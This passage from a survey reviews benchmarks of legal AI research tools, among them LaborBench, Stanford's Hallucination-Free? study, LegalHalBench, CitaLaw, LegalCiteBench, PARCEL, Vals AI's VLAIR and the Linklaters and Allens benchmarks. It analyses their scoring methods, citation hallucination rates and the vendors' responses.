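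Afane and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gaps. States use different words for the same idea, and the relevant text may be in a definition or a cross-reference, so a keyword search can miss it.

### How far the correction holds

The researchers reviewed only the cases where STARA and the department disagreed. Nobody checked whether the statute supported the answer when both answered yes, and, as Afane and colleagues acknowledge, nobody systematically rechecked the cases where both answered no. Some laws are therefore probably still missing from the key. STARA found 87% of the laws that the department had listed. If it also found 87% of those that the department had missed, the 135 it found would be out of about 155, leaving about 20 missing. That would lower STARA's corrected accuracy by about one point. More laws could be missing, because STARA's keyword filter may miss the same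 oddly worded provisions as a lawyer's search.

Some of the omissions may also have been deliberate. The reviewers added Missouri to the key as a state that offers another way of counting wages for people who don't qualify under the usual method. They noted that parts of the Missouri statute depend on a federal act of 2009, but counted it because the basic authorisation was there. The department's lawyers may have seen the same statute and decided that it did not apply. In Michigan, by contrast, STARA cited a formula for benefit years that began before October 2000, and the reviewers counted that as an error. Many of the 44 reasoning errors involved expired provisions like this one, since the prompts did not specify whether such provisions should count.

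The people who settled these questions were not independent of STARA. Ho is an author of both the STARA paper and the follow-up, and he and Hariri created LaborBench. Surani and colleagues also thank Hariri and Ouyang, another author of the follow-up, for feedback on the STARA paper. Afane and colleagues do not report a second reviewer who did not know which system had given each answer. However, they ruled against STARA 46 times, and they print the statutes behind several of their decisions, so a lawyer could check those. According to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, STARA is in closed beta and outsiders need the lab's permission to use it, which makes repeating the whole test harder.

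### Corrections for one system only

Afane and colleagues did not check all of the commercial tools' apparent errors. They give three reasons:

- Westlaw AI had 596 wrong yeses according to the key, too many to review by hand.
- Lexis+ AI had only 97, and many of them overlapped with STARA's.
- In a sample of three questions, the reviewers upheld 7 of STARA's 9 disputed answers but only 5 of Westlaw AI's 47, so most of Westlaw AI's errors were probably real.

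The reason for skipping Lexis+ AI is weak, because it had about half as many disputed answers as STARA and the reviewers had already settled many of them through the overlap. In the sample, the reviewers upheld 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 disputed answers. The sample somewhat favours STARA, because five of its seven upheld answers come from the self-employment question that prompted the review.

The evidence against Westlaw AI is stronger. The appendix covers two more questions, on which the reviewers upheld 6 of Westlaw AI's 37 disputed answers. Over all five questions, they upheld 11 of 84, or 13%. At that rate, about 78 of the 596 would be real laws.

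Afane and colleagues could also have made the comparison fair by rescoring Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI on the corrected key. The 135 corrections apply to every system, so this would not have required reading another statute. They published no such scores, but the possible gains are limited. If Westlaw AI had answered yes in all 135 cases, its accuracy would rise by 135/1,647, or 8 points, to 66%. Lexis+ AI could have been right in at most 97 of them, and would then have been wrong in the other 38, for a net gain of about 4 points, to 68%. STARA would still be far ahead at 92%.

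The ranking therefore looks safe, but the 92% comes from a different answer key than the 58% and 64%. The fairer comparison with the other systems uses STARA's 83%, though 92% is a better estimate of how often it was right.

The earlier STARA paper treated competing tools more evenly. In a search for federal crimes, Surani and colleagues compared STARA with Westlaw's survey tool and with research tools from OpenAI and Google. STARA found 514 criminal provisions that were missing from the best existing list. The researchers read every provision that a competing tool had found and that neither STARA nor the list contained, and credited the tool when it was right. This was manageable because the competing tools found at most 282 provisions each. To estimate STARA's precision, the researchers read a random sample of 50 results. In the unemployment test, checking a sample of 50 disputed answers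 from each system would have been fairer than checking all of one system's and a few of the others'.

Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis seems to have replied publicly to the 2026 study. Thomson Reuters did respond to *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), an earlier test of the same companies' tools by a team that also included Ho. It thanked the researchers and described its own testing, in which two lawyers grade answers to real research questions. In May, Thomson Reuters (2026) published an account of CoCoBench, an in-house benchmark of tasks written by lawyers. Both companies may have improved their survey tools since Afane and colleagues tested them.

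The answer key could also improve, because the U.S. Department of Labor invites corrections to its survey. Hariri and Ho say the department's team seems willing to share its citations in future. With those citations, LaborBench could score whether a system cites the right statute, as well as its yes-or-no answer.

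## Commercial research tools checked for whether the source supports the answer

Two years before the test of survey tools, researchers led from Stanford University read the sources cited by commercial research tools to check whether they supported the answers. This was a stricter standard than LaborBench's yes-or-no scoring. Magesh, Surani and colleagues published the work as *Hallucination-Free?*, first as a preprint in May 2024 and then in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025.

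The researchers call their study the first preregistered evaluation of commercial legal research tools, meaning that they filed the questions and the plan before running the test so that nobody could keep only the questions on which the tools did badly. They later reworded 15 of the 202 questions slightly and listed each change.

The team tested LexisNexis' Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Before answering, Lexis+ AI and AI-Assisted Research search court decisions, statutes and regulations, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guidance written by Thomson Reuters' lawyers. For comparison, the team ran GPT-4 without a search tool.

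### Coding correctness and grounding

The questions fell into four groups:

| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Can a private person sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act in the Eighth Circuit? |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a Colorado case holding the opposite of what a Colorado court had held |
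| Factual recall | 30 | In which year did the court decide *Riley v. Albany Savings Bank*? |

Twenty questions came word for word from LegalBench and another twenty from a bar examination course. The team wrote or adapted the rest.

The researchers coded each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. An answer was incorrect if it contained any false statement, even one that did not matter to the question. It was a refusal if the tool declined to answer or wrote something irrelevant. An answer that covered only part of the question still counted as correct if it contained no false statements.

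The researchers then coded the correct answers for groundedness, which is close to what earlier sections called support. Suppose a tool answers that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. If it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision that recognised the right, the answer is grounded. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning, the answer is misgrounded. If it cites nothing, the answer is ungrounded.

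| Correctness | Groundedness | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| Refusal | Not coded | Incomplete |
| Incorrect | Not coded | Hallucinated |

"Hallucinated" therefore covers more than invented cases. It includes both wrong answers and right answers that rest on the wrong source, so the published rates don't show how often the citation was the only error.

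Deciding whether a court opinion establishes a claim takes judgment, and two lawyers may disagree. One of three people coded each answer. A fourth, who had only the written instructions, then coded a random sample of 48 answers and reached the same final label on 85.4% of them, or 41. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

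The coders' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77, which Magesh and colleagues consider substantial. That figure implies that the coders would have agreed on about 37% of answers by chance. They differed on about one answer in seven, so a gap of a few points between two tools would be weak evidence that one is better. The gaps the study found between the best and worst tools were much larger.

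### Rates for the products of spring 2024

The researchers tested Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI between 22 March and 22 April 2024, and AI-Assisted Research in late May. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all answers. The fourth is calculated from them and excludes incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers | Average words |
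|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 | 175 |

Stanford HAI's summary, *AI on Trial*, puts Westlaw's hallucination rate slightly higher, at more than 34%. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% only because it gave no usable answer to most questions. When it gave an answer with a source, nearly half the time the answer was wrong or the source didn't support it.

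Westlaw's tool wrote much longer answers than Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement makes an answer incorrect. If every word had carried the same risk in both tools, length alone would have raised the rate from 21% for Lexis+ AI to about 31% for Westlaw. Westlaw's actual rate was 44%, so length probably explains a little under half of the gap.

One of Westlaw's answers said the Supreme Court established in *Robers v. United States* that when a lender receives the collateral behind a fraudulent loan, this counts as a return of part of the loan money. The case exists and deals with this issue, but the Court held the opposite. A lookup tool would have confirmed the citation, and a busy lawyer who recognised the name and topic might have done the same.

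Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that makes sleeping on state-owned land without permission a misdemeanour, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The background section of that opinion does describe the law, but the answer didn't mention that the Missouri Supreme Court struck it down in the same opinion.

Because the tools show which documents they retrieved, the researchers could often work out a likely cause. An answer can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

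| Contributing cause, % of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47 | 20 | 34 |
| The source did not apply (wrong court, wrong statute, overruled) | 38 | 23 | 34 |
| The model misread or misreasoned | 28 | 61 | 49 |
| The model accepted a user's mistake | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Westlaw's search was often good enough, but the model then drew the wrong conclusion from what it found. Hariri and Ho saw a similar problem with general models, which often cited another provision even though the governing one was in the prompt.

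The researchers also noticed Westlaw answers that repeated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software removes citations to decisions flagged as bad law but leaves the sentence in place. If so, it removes the citations readers need to check the claims that are most likely to be false.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that the team had used the wrong product. In a statement that infoDOCKET reproduced, the company said Ask Practical Law AI is not intended for research in primary law, meaning statutes and cases, and would understandably do badly at it. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) noted that the study had quoted a claim by Thomson Reuters executive Mike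 Dahn that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", although he had been talking about AI-Assisted Research.

The objection was reasonable, but the company had caused part of the problem by refusing the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research three times. It granted access after the first results came out, and the team added the product. AI-Assisted Research answered accurately about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but also hallucinated about twice as often. According to TaxProf Blog, many people had not expected the new results to be less flattering.

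According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), Dahn then replied that internal testing showed an accuracy of about 90%, "based on how our customers use it". Outsiders cannot check that figure, and it is hard to compare with the study's 42%, which counts every incomplete answer as a failure. Counting all of those answers as successes would raise the study's figure only to 67%, so the questions or the standards must also have differed.

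Magesh and colleagues concede that they made their questions hard on purpose and that the questions do not represent what lawyers ordinarily ask, which only the vendors know. They wanted to find out whether retrieval had solved the problem, as some of the marketing claimed, and a 17% hallucination rate on hard questions is enough to show that it had not. Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, told Artificial Lawyer that vendors had over-promised (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024).

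LexisNexis used the study as an advertisement. In the title of its response, which begins *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company claims it does so at more than three times the rate of the Thomson Reuters product. That ratio compares Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI was about one and a half times as accurate as AI-Assisted Research.

The company added that it had not promised perfection, only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues reject this definition of hallucination-free because a tool could meet it by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question. In a later post, *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) suggested replacing "hallucination" with "errors" or "inaccuracies", because many people take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication. "Errors" is the clearer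 word for the mistakes in the study, since most of the published examples cite real cases.

The rates are out of date. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool after the April 2024 runs, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to describe older versions of the products. The 2026 test of fifty-state surveys also found serious errors in both companies' tools, but it covered a different feature. The coding scheme would still work on any tool that answers questions and cites sources.

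### LegalHalBench

The Stanford method takes a lot of work. The researchers had to paste each question into the products by hand and then read the sources, which is partly why they used only 202 questions. Other teams have tried to automate the checking, with mixed success.

Some citation errors are harder to detect than others. *LexAgentHallu* gives two examples from China's Civil Code. A program can reject a citation of Article 1300 because the code has only 1,260 articles. But if a model writes that Article 1062 governs spouses' shared debts, a program must compare that claim with the text of the article, which governs their shared property.

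Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, built LegalHalBench from 1,988 Chinese questions. Most of the civil questions came from a law firm's telephone and online consultations, and the criminal ones from court judgments. Each answer gets three automatic scores:

- Existence is the share of cited statutes whose name, number and text all match a real provision.
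- Relevance is an LLM judge's rating, from 0 to 10, of how useful the law in the cited statute is for the question.
- Truth is an LLM judge's rating, also from 0 to 10, of whether the advice agrees with a reference statute.

| Model | Existence (%) | Relevance | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.8 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 16.0 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| GLM4-Chat-9B | 6.5 | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| GLM4-Chat-9B, fine-tuned by Hu and colleagues | 38.4 | 7.0 | 9.1 |

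GPT-4o-mini almost never reproduced a statute correctly, yet its advice scored 8.9 out of 10 for truth. A model can know roughly what the law requires without remembering the text, as Liao's Taiwanese results also suggest. But the truth scale is lenient, giving 3 points out of 5 (6 out of 10) to advice that the statute neither supports nor contradicts. The judge's instructions also give full marks to advice that explicitly mentions the reference statute, without requiring the statute to support it.

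Existence is the most reliable of the three scores. On a sample of 100 answers, it agreed with the majority view of three lawyers 98% of the time. The truth score's rank correlation with the lawyers' ratings was only 0.62. However, the existence score does not cover every citation, because the language model that extracts them is instructed to ignore any statute that the answer names without giving its content. An answer that cites only "Article 1146 of the Civil Code" would therefore leave nothing to check.

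One score compares the cited statute with the question, and another compares the advice with a reference statute. The larger gap is that neither compares the cited statute with the advice. *Robers* could therefore pass, because the case is real and relevant to the question, and the truth score doesn't check it.

### CitaLaw

*CitaLaw* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares the source with the answer, but the model under test does not choose the source. The benchmark has 500 short questions from the public, taken from LawBench, and 500 long ones from China's legal qualification examination. A search program finds relevant material among about 500,000 documents. For the public's questions, another program attaches one law article to the sentence of the answer closest to it in meaning. A Chinese legal model, DISC-LawLLM, then estimates how strongly the article implies that sentence. Answers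 for practitioners can also receive precedents, and for these the judging model compares the circumstances, the illegal acts and the legal decision separately.

On the public's questions, Llama 3 scored 86.7 for citation quality when its prompt included the retrieved law. When the models answered without a source and the program attached an article afterwards, Llama 3 still scored 67.4 and Qwen2 scored 72.4. A high score is possible here because an answer from memory may agree with the law, but a reader who saw such a score could easily assume that the model had used sources.

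The score also depends on which model is the judge. Zhang and colleagues used DISC-LawLLM, and had people rate how well the sources implied the answers to 50 questions from the practitioners' set. Its ratings agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.69. When Zhang and colleagues tried other legal models as judges, the results differed most on the public's questions, which the human ratings did not cover.

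Attaching one article to one sentence leaves the rest of the answer unchecked. In the Stanford study, a single unsupported claim could be enough for an answer to count as hallucinated. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) criticises CitaLaw and LegalHalBench more broadly for measuring parts of a legal basis without scoring the claim, the authority and the context together.

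### LegalCiteBench

LegalCiteBench has 23,646 items drawn from 1,000 American court opinions, and models answer them from memory. No model scored above 7 out of 100 on recalling the cases in those opinions. Chen and colleagues also measured what the models did when they failed, across three tasks: listing the cases a court cited, completing a partial list, and identifying a case from an anonymised description.

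misleading answer rate = low-scoring answers that name a specific case or citation ÷ all low-scoring answers

The 21 models nearly always named cases, even when their answers scored poorly. For 20 of them, more than 94% of the answers that scored 40 points or fewer out of 100 still named cases. The figure for the other model, gpt-5-mini, was 89.2%.

An answer can count as misleading even if every citation in it is correct. If a court cited 20 cases and a model lists only five of them, precision is 1 and recall is 0.25, so F1 is 0.40, which is low enough to be marked misleading. Real cases that suit the question also count as errors if the court did not cite them. Reviewers checked a sample of the unmatched citations to separate invented cases from real ones, but this did not change the scores. Typical scores were below 7, so more generous marking would probably not change the result for many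 answers, but the rate of misleading answers still overstates how often models invent cases.

Another LegalCiteBench task gives the model a short legal analysis and asks whether it can cite a certain case for the stated principle. Scores ranged from 67 to 96, far higher than for recall. In the published example, the analysis names a Utah decision on the estate of Gordon Warren Womack, and the model must decide whether the lawyer can cite a Kansas case about a hospital for the same principle. A model can spot the mismatch by comparing the two names in the prompt, without judging whether the case supports the principle, which explains the high scores. Mistral-7B scored highest on this task, despite scoring below 3 on recall. LegalCiteBench therefore tests whether a model can name the right authority, but hardly tests whether it knows what that authority establishes.

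Automatic labels can also miss errors when researchers build tests for error-detection software. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) altered citations in real court briefs to test whether software would notice. It also took 300 model answers about cases' central holdings from an earlier dataset. That dataset's automatic labels gave only a lower bound on the number of hallucinations, so the researchers checked all 300 answers by hand.

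### A claim-by-claim test of support

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) comes closest to automating what the Stanford coders did. Its benchmark, PARCEL, uses the short explanations that American lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". The model under test gets the full text of the decision and one such claim, and must label the decision as supporting the claim, refuting it, or not containing the information.

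Demir and Canbaz took 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court and had a language model write supported claims for them in the style of real briefs. They then had a model distort these claims, for example by reversing the outcome, crediting the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge, or adding a precedent the court never mentioned. This produced 3,396 claims, with twice as many refuted claims as either of the other two kinds.

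Seven models took the test, with these results:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Refuted claims passed as supported (%) | Missing claims passed as supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 97 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95 | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 94 | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93 | 3.0 | 12.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90 | 6.7 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | 9.1 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81 | 4.4 | 48.8 |

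Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage. It extracted the model examples from the briefs, and it apparently also wrote the claims, so it may have been judging its own phrasing.

The seven models caught claims that contradicted the decision much more easily than claims about things it never mentioned. On average, they accepted 4.3% of the first kind as supported and 15.4% of the second. Invented precedents were the hardest to detect, with an average accuracy of 72%, and Llama 3.3 caught only 24% of them. A model can identify a contradiction from one conflicting sentence, but it has to check the whole decision to establish that something is missing.

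A checker with these average error rates would still be a useful first filter. If a brief had 100 such claims and 10 had no basis in the cited opinion, the checker would flag eight or nine of those ten and wrongly flag about two of the 90 sound ones. A lawyer would then read about ten opinions instead of 100, but would miss one or two bad citations.

Some of the apparent errors are open to dispute. One claim describes an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision mentions only a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law, which defines that offence. The correct answer in the key is that the information is missing, and at least six of the seven models got the claim wrong, mostly by marking it as supported. Demir and Canbaz conclude that models let their general legal knowledge override the text, which is dangerous when the knowledge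 is wrong. But a lawyer who looked up the section would probably accept the description, and the Stanford coders accepted indirect support through a document that the cited source cites.

PARCEL also gives the model the right opinion and asks only about its text. It doesn't cover whether the opinion is still good law, and many of the errors in the Stanford study came from relying on outdated law. In a trial run before that study, Lexis+ AI answered a question on abortion law with the "undue burden" test and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. That case is real and describes the test, so a text check would probably find support. No court had overturned it, and LexisNexis' citator marked it as sound. But the test comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. To catch the mistake, a checker would have to trace the test back to *Casey* and look up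 whether that case was still good law.

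## Law firms' questions marked by lawyers

For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a study of legal research tools, lawyers and law librarians marked answers to 200 questions from American law firms. They checked that each source supported its point and was still good law, as lawyers do when reviewing a colleague's research. The answers came from four AI products and from practising lawyers, and the markers did not know where each answer came from.

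### Questions, products and a lawyer baseline

Reed Smith, Paul Hastings, Paul Weiss and other firms supplied the questions, each with a model answer, the sources they expected and other signs of a correct answer. The ten question types include surveys of the laws of all fifty states.

Three of the products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, specialise in legal research. The fourth, ChatGPT, was included because readers of an earlier report had most often asked for a general tool. In July 2025 the organisers put each question to each product at least three times, with no follow-up prompts. An American law firm supplied lawyers with research experience, who had two weeks to answer the same questions using any tool except generative AI. They averaged about 23 minutes per question, according to LawSites.

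The questions contained hints such as "Search federal case law to answer this question", because some of the products let users filter by jurisdiction. Vals AI acknowledges that the study may therefore not have fully tested how well the products find sources. Knowing where to look is a good part of the road contract problem, and a similar hint would direct the auditor to national statutes and regulations.

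The organisers removed anything that could identify a participant, including links to proprietary databases. At least two evaluators then marked each answer using a reference answer and the expected sources. The organisers averaged the evaluators' marks, and a third evaluator checked every mark of zero.

They did not use automatic grading because correct responses to research questions can vary so much. Some questions have a single correct source, while others have "an almost limitless number of potential sources". A program that matched citations to a list, like the one in the AI Act challenge, would have marked many valid sources as extras.

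### Forty per cent for citations

The evaluators marked three things:

- accuracy, meaning that the answer is right and leaves out nothing important (50% of the score)
- authoritativeness, meaning that it cites relevant and valid sources (40%)
- appropriateness, meaning that a lawyer could pass it straight to a client or colleague (10%)

Vals AI drew on earlier studies and industry comments to design this scheme, but gives no reason for the exact weights. Accuracy and authoritativeness each have a scale from 0 to 3, and appropriateness has one from 0 to 2. The table shows how the mark for authoritativeness affects the score of an otherwise perfect answer.

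| Mark | Citations in the answer | Contribution to score (%) | Total score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The expected sources, with only minor errors of form, and perhaps other valid ones | 40 | 100 |
| 2 | Relevant and valid sources that are weaker than the expected ones, such as a lower court's decision | 26.7 | 86.7 |
| 1 | Some of the expected sources, but also citations that don't support the answer, or claims with no citation | 13.3 | 73.3 |
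| 0 | No citations, or none that supports the answer | 0 | 60 |

A correct, clear answer with no citations therefore scores 60%, and a correct answer that cites only invented cases can score the same. The Stanford coders would have labelled the first answer incomplete and the second hallucinated. An answer that gets the law wrong but cites all the expected sources can score up to 50%.

The question in the study's only fifty-state survey was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The lawyers' answer was correct in substance, according to Vals AI, but it relied mostly on a handful of public sources. It scored 55%, close to the 60% limit.

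### Higher scores than the lawyers

The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy, the legal products averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT, while the lawyers scored 71%. The clearest difference between the products was in authoritativeness, where the legal products averaged 76% and ChatGPT scored 70%. Authoritativeness counts for 40% of the overall score, so this difference adds 2.4 points, which is probably most of the legal products' small lead over ChatGPT.

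Vals AI concludes that access to proprietary databases makes a difference, but the expected sources in its published examples all link to free websites, such as Justia, FindLaw and government pages. ChatGPT could search the web, so it may have lost marks by choosing a news article over a freely available statute. In Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on the study, said that this might be easy to fix and that she was mildly surprised ChatGPT did not already look for proper legal sources first.

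Scores were 14 points lower on average when a question involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's score did not drop. Only 14 questions were of this kind, so a single failure had a large effect. Counsel Stack timed out on the fifty-state survey, which alone would have lowered its average on these questions by five or six points. Alexi summarised a secondary source without trying to find each state's law.

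The comparison with the lawyers contains figures that don't fit together. Vals AI reports that the AI products' average beat the lawyers on 150 of the 200 questions. It also reports that the AI products won by an average of 31 points on questions where they did better and lost by an average of 9 where they did worse. If all of this described the same comparison, the products would lead by at least 21 points overall:

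(150 × 31 − 50 × 9) ÷ 200 = 21

The published lead is between 5 and 9 points. These margins may come from individual products or another subset of the answers, so the overall scores are safer to rely on.

### How short answers lost marks

The lawyers had fewer zeros than the AI products but more answers with partial credit. Vals AI attributes this to the lawyers' short, direct answers, which may have left out parts of the model answer. The marking scale penalises such omissions more heavily than excess length. An answer that reaches the right conclusion but omits part of the model answer can drop from 3 to 2 for accuracy and lose 16.7 points, while one that is too long drops from 2 to 1 for appropriateness and loses 5.

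One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits and trade associations. The reference answer gives the general rule that it does not and the exceptions for groups that pursue their members' financial interests, citing the statute and two court decisions. The lawyers cited the statutory definition and one court ruling but did not explain the exceptions, and scored 18%. The AI products covered the exceptions in detail and scored between 80% and 100%.

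Another question was whether California law allows rescission or treble damages "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers scored 100% and the AI products between 3% and 80%. The lawyers understood that the question was about selling securities. Some of the products treated it as a real estate question, and others failed to find the right provisions.

Artificial Lawyer points out that the lawyers also seem to have had no strong incentive to keep working on each question, and no supervising partner to send back weak answers. Their 69% is a baseline for lawyers working quickly and alone, which is not how a law firm prepares important advice.

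### Faulty questions and unexplained marks

Two of the questions named the wrong jurisdiction. The organisers corrected one and collected new answers from everybody. They learned of the other only after the vendors had closed access to their products, so they dropped it. The lawyers and three of the four products had spotted the mistake in that question and answered under the right law. Dropping it was fair to the participants, but the question had accidentally tested whether they would correct a user, which the Stanford researchers tested on purpose with their false-premise questions.

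The human evaluators could use their discretion when a model answer was slightly wrong or incomplete, which was impossible with LaborBench's fixed yes-or-no key. They probably needed to do so at times. For example, the model answer to the California question mentions rescission and damages but not whether the damages can be trebled, although the client had asked about that.

The model answer to the fifty-state survey lists three states as of March 2025 and notes that Colorado's law would lapse on 1 July. The products answered in July, when only the other two laws were still in force. ChatGPT named those two, but an evaluator who only counted states against the model answer might have marked it down.

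Evaluators' discretion can also produce unexplained marks. When asked for the 2025–2026 campaign contribution limits, ChatGPT gave no answer and suggested looking at the Federal Election Commission's website. The evaluators still gave it half a point on average, "for unknown reasons", according to Vals AI. The study does not report how often two evaluators agreed, so it is hard to know how much a gap of one or two points between products means.

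### Vendors who stayed out

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, whose research tools had done badly in the Stanford study, did not take part. vLex agreed to take part with its product Vincent AI but withdrew before publication. A spokesperson told LawSites that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* (2025) notes that vendors had signed up for legal research when it was part of a broader study, then opted out when it became a separate one.

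The study let any vendor withdraw its product before publication. This probably helped persuade companies to join, but it also means that results were published only for products whose makers were content with them. The average for legal products might have been lower with the withdrawn products included. Artificial Lawyer suggests that large vendors have more to lose from a comparison, even if they fall only one point short. It also says they can fairly complain that three months passed between the test and the report. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is one of its customers.

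Thomson Reuters says its in-house benchmark, CoCoBench, records what a system cited, where it found the source and whether the source supports the claim. This tests support more directly than a mark out of three does. But the company runs the test on its own products, and a law firm cannot use it to compare them with a competitor's.

### Linklaters and the marks for clarity

The London law firm Linklaters had been marking AI answers in a similar way since 2023. Its *UK – The LinksAI English law benchmark* (2023) describes 50 questions from ten areas of practice, pitched at a specialist lawyer with two years' experience. One is whether copyright can protect a pile of bricks, according to a separate Linklaters article. Senior lawyers from each area mark the answers out of 10, giving up to 5 marks for substance, 3 for citations and 2 for clarity.

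In the first round, Google's Bard had the highest score, 4.4 out of 10, followed by GPT-3 with 3.3 and GPT-4 with 3.2. The models averaged 1.3 out of 5 for substance, 0.8 out of 3 for citations and 1.4 out of 2 for clarity. Clarity was worth a fifth of the available marks but made up two fifths of the marks the models earned. Linklaters thought clear writing made legally wrong answers more dangerous, because they looked more reliable than they were, but such answers still earn marks for clarity under the marking scheme.

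In February 2025, Linklaters reported scores of 6.4 for OpenAI's o1 and 6.0 for Gemini 2.0, with large gains in both substance and citations. The models were much newer, but some of the two-point rise may come from the prompts, which the firm had said after the first round it would make more sophisticated, according to the Law Gazette. The lawyers who marked the second round felt the models had "tried too hard", often giving the right answer with a lot of extra and repeated material.

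A model that always gave correct, clear answers but never cited any authority would get 7 marks from Linklaters (5 for substance, 0 for citations and 2 for clarity), more than the best average any model has achieved. It would be better on substance than the models Linklaters tested. But the firm advises against using any of those models for legal advice without expert supervision, and a lawyer supervising this one would have to find the authority for every answer from scratch.

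### Allens and three attempts at each question

The Australian law firm Allens runs a sister benchmark with Linklaters, which also uses 5, 3 and 2 marks. For *The Allens AI Australian law benchmark* (Allens, 2025), 23 senior lawyers marked six general models' answers to 30 questions. The firm tested one of the models both with and without web search. Like Linklaters, Allens left out specialised legal tools, saying that single prompts might not test them fairly.

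Each model answered each question three times, because a model can answer a question well once and badly the next time. This gave the lawyers 630 answers to mark. Every model gave a high-scoring answer to at least one question, but the quality of its answers varied across the set. DeepSeek R1 was the only model to get full marks on all three attempts at any question.

Allens kept marking by hand so that its lawyers could pick up nuances and notice when an answer included foreign law. One question concerned how a court would interpret a patent claim in light of advances in gene editing. Nearly all the answers referred to the "doctrine of equivalents", which is part of American and British patent law but not Australian law.

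Citations remained the weakest part. Average marks for substance rose from 1.92 out of 5 in 2024 to 4.3 in 2025. For citations, Allens gives two sets of averages that disagree:

| Where the averages appear | Lowest, out of 3 | Highest, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of overall scores | 1.19 (Gemini 1.5) | 1.60 (o1) |
| Discussion of citations | 0.64 (Gemini 1.5) | 1.62 (GPT-4o) |

The best model earned only a little over half of the marks on either set. GPT-4o invented a source in only one answer, but 46% of its answers got 1 mark out of 3. It often cited blog posts or law firms' websites instead of the statute or case, and when it cited the right statute, it left out the section.

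An answer with even one invented citation scores 0 out of 3 for citations, however good the others are. Invented citations can be very plausible. Linklaters' *Australia – Allens AI Australian Law Benchmark* describes a case that Claude 2 invented in the 2024 round. It closely resembled an English decision involving the airline easyJet, but with an Australian court and Jetstar as the airline.

The scale has no score for an answer without citations, since 0 is for fictional citations and 1 for incorrect ones. If the markers gave such an answer 0, it could still score 7 out of 10 overall, the same as at Linklaters. In 23% of the answers, the underlying case or statute was missing or made up. Allens reports the two problems as one figure, although a missing citation takes the lawyer some time to find and an invented one could end up before a judge.

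An answer with full marks for substance and clarity can have incorrect citations and still score 8, the level that Allens calls high quality, because the scale gives one mark for incorrect citations.

The markers could also be generous. Allens prints an answer from Gemini 1.5 on whether directors can be liable after a cyber attack, which scored 10 out of 10. The answer names two sections of the Corporations Act but mentions guidance from the financial regulator and court decisions without identifying any of them. It still got 3 out of 3 for citations. Allens' explanation of the mark mentions a "hypothetical sale" that is not in the question, so at least the explanation may belong to another answer.

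The 2025 questions were the same as in 2024, so the two years' results can be compared. But Allens had put its first report online, and it accepts that newer models may have learned from the commentary and sample answers, although it found no answers copied word for word.

### The 2026 successor

Neither law firm seems to have published a 2026 edition. In November 2026, Linklaters' page still listed February 2025 as the latest update, although the firm had promised to test GPT-5.

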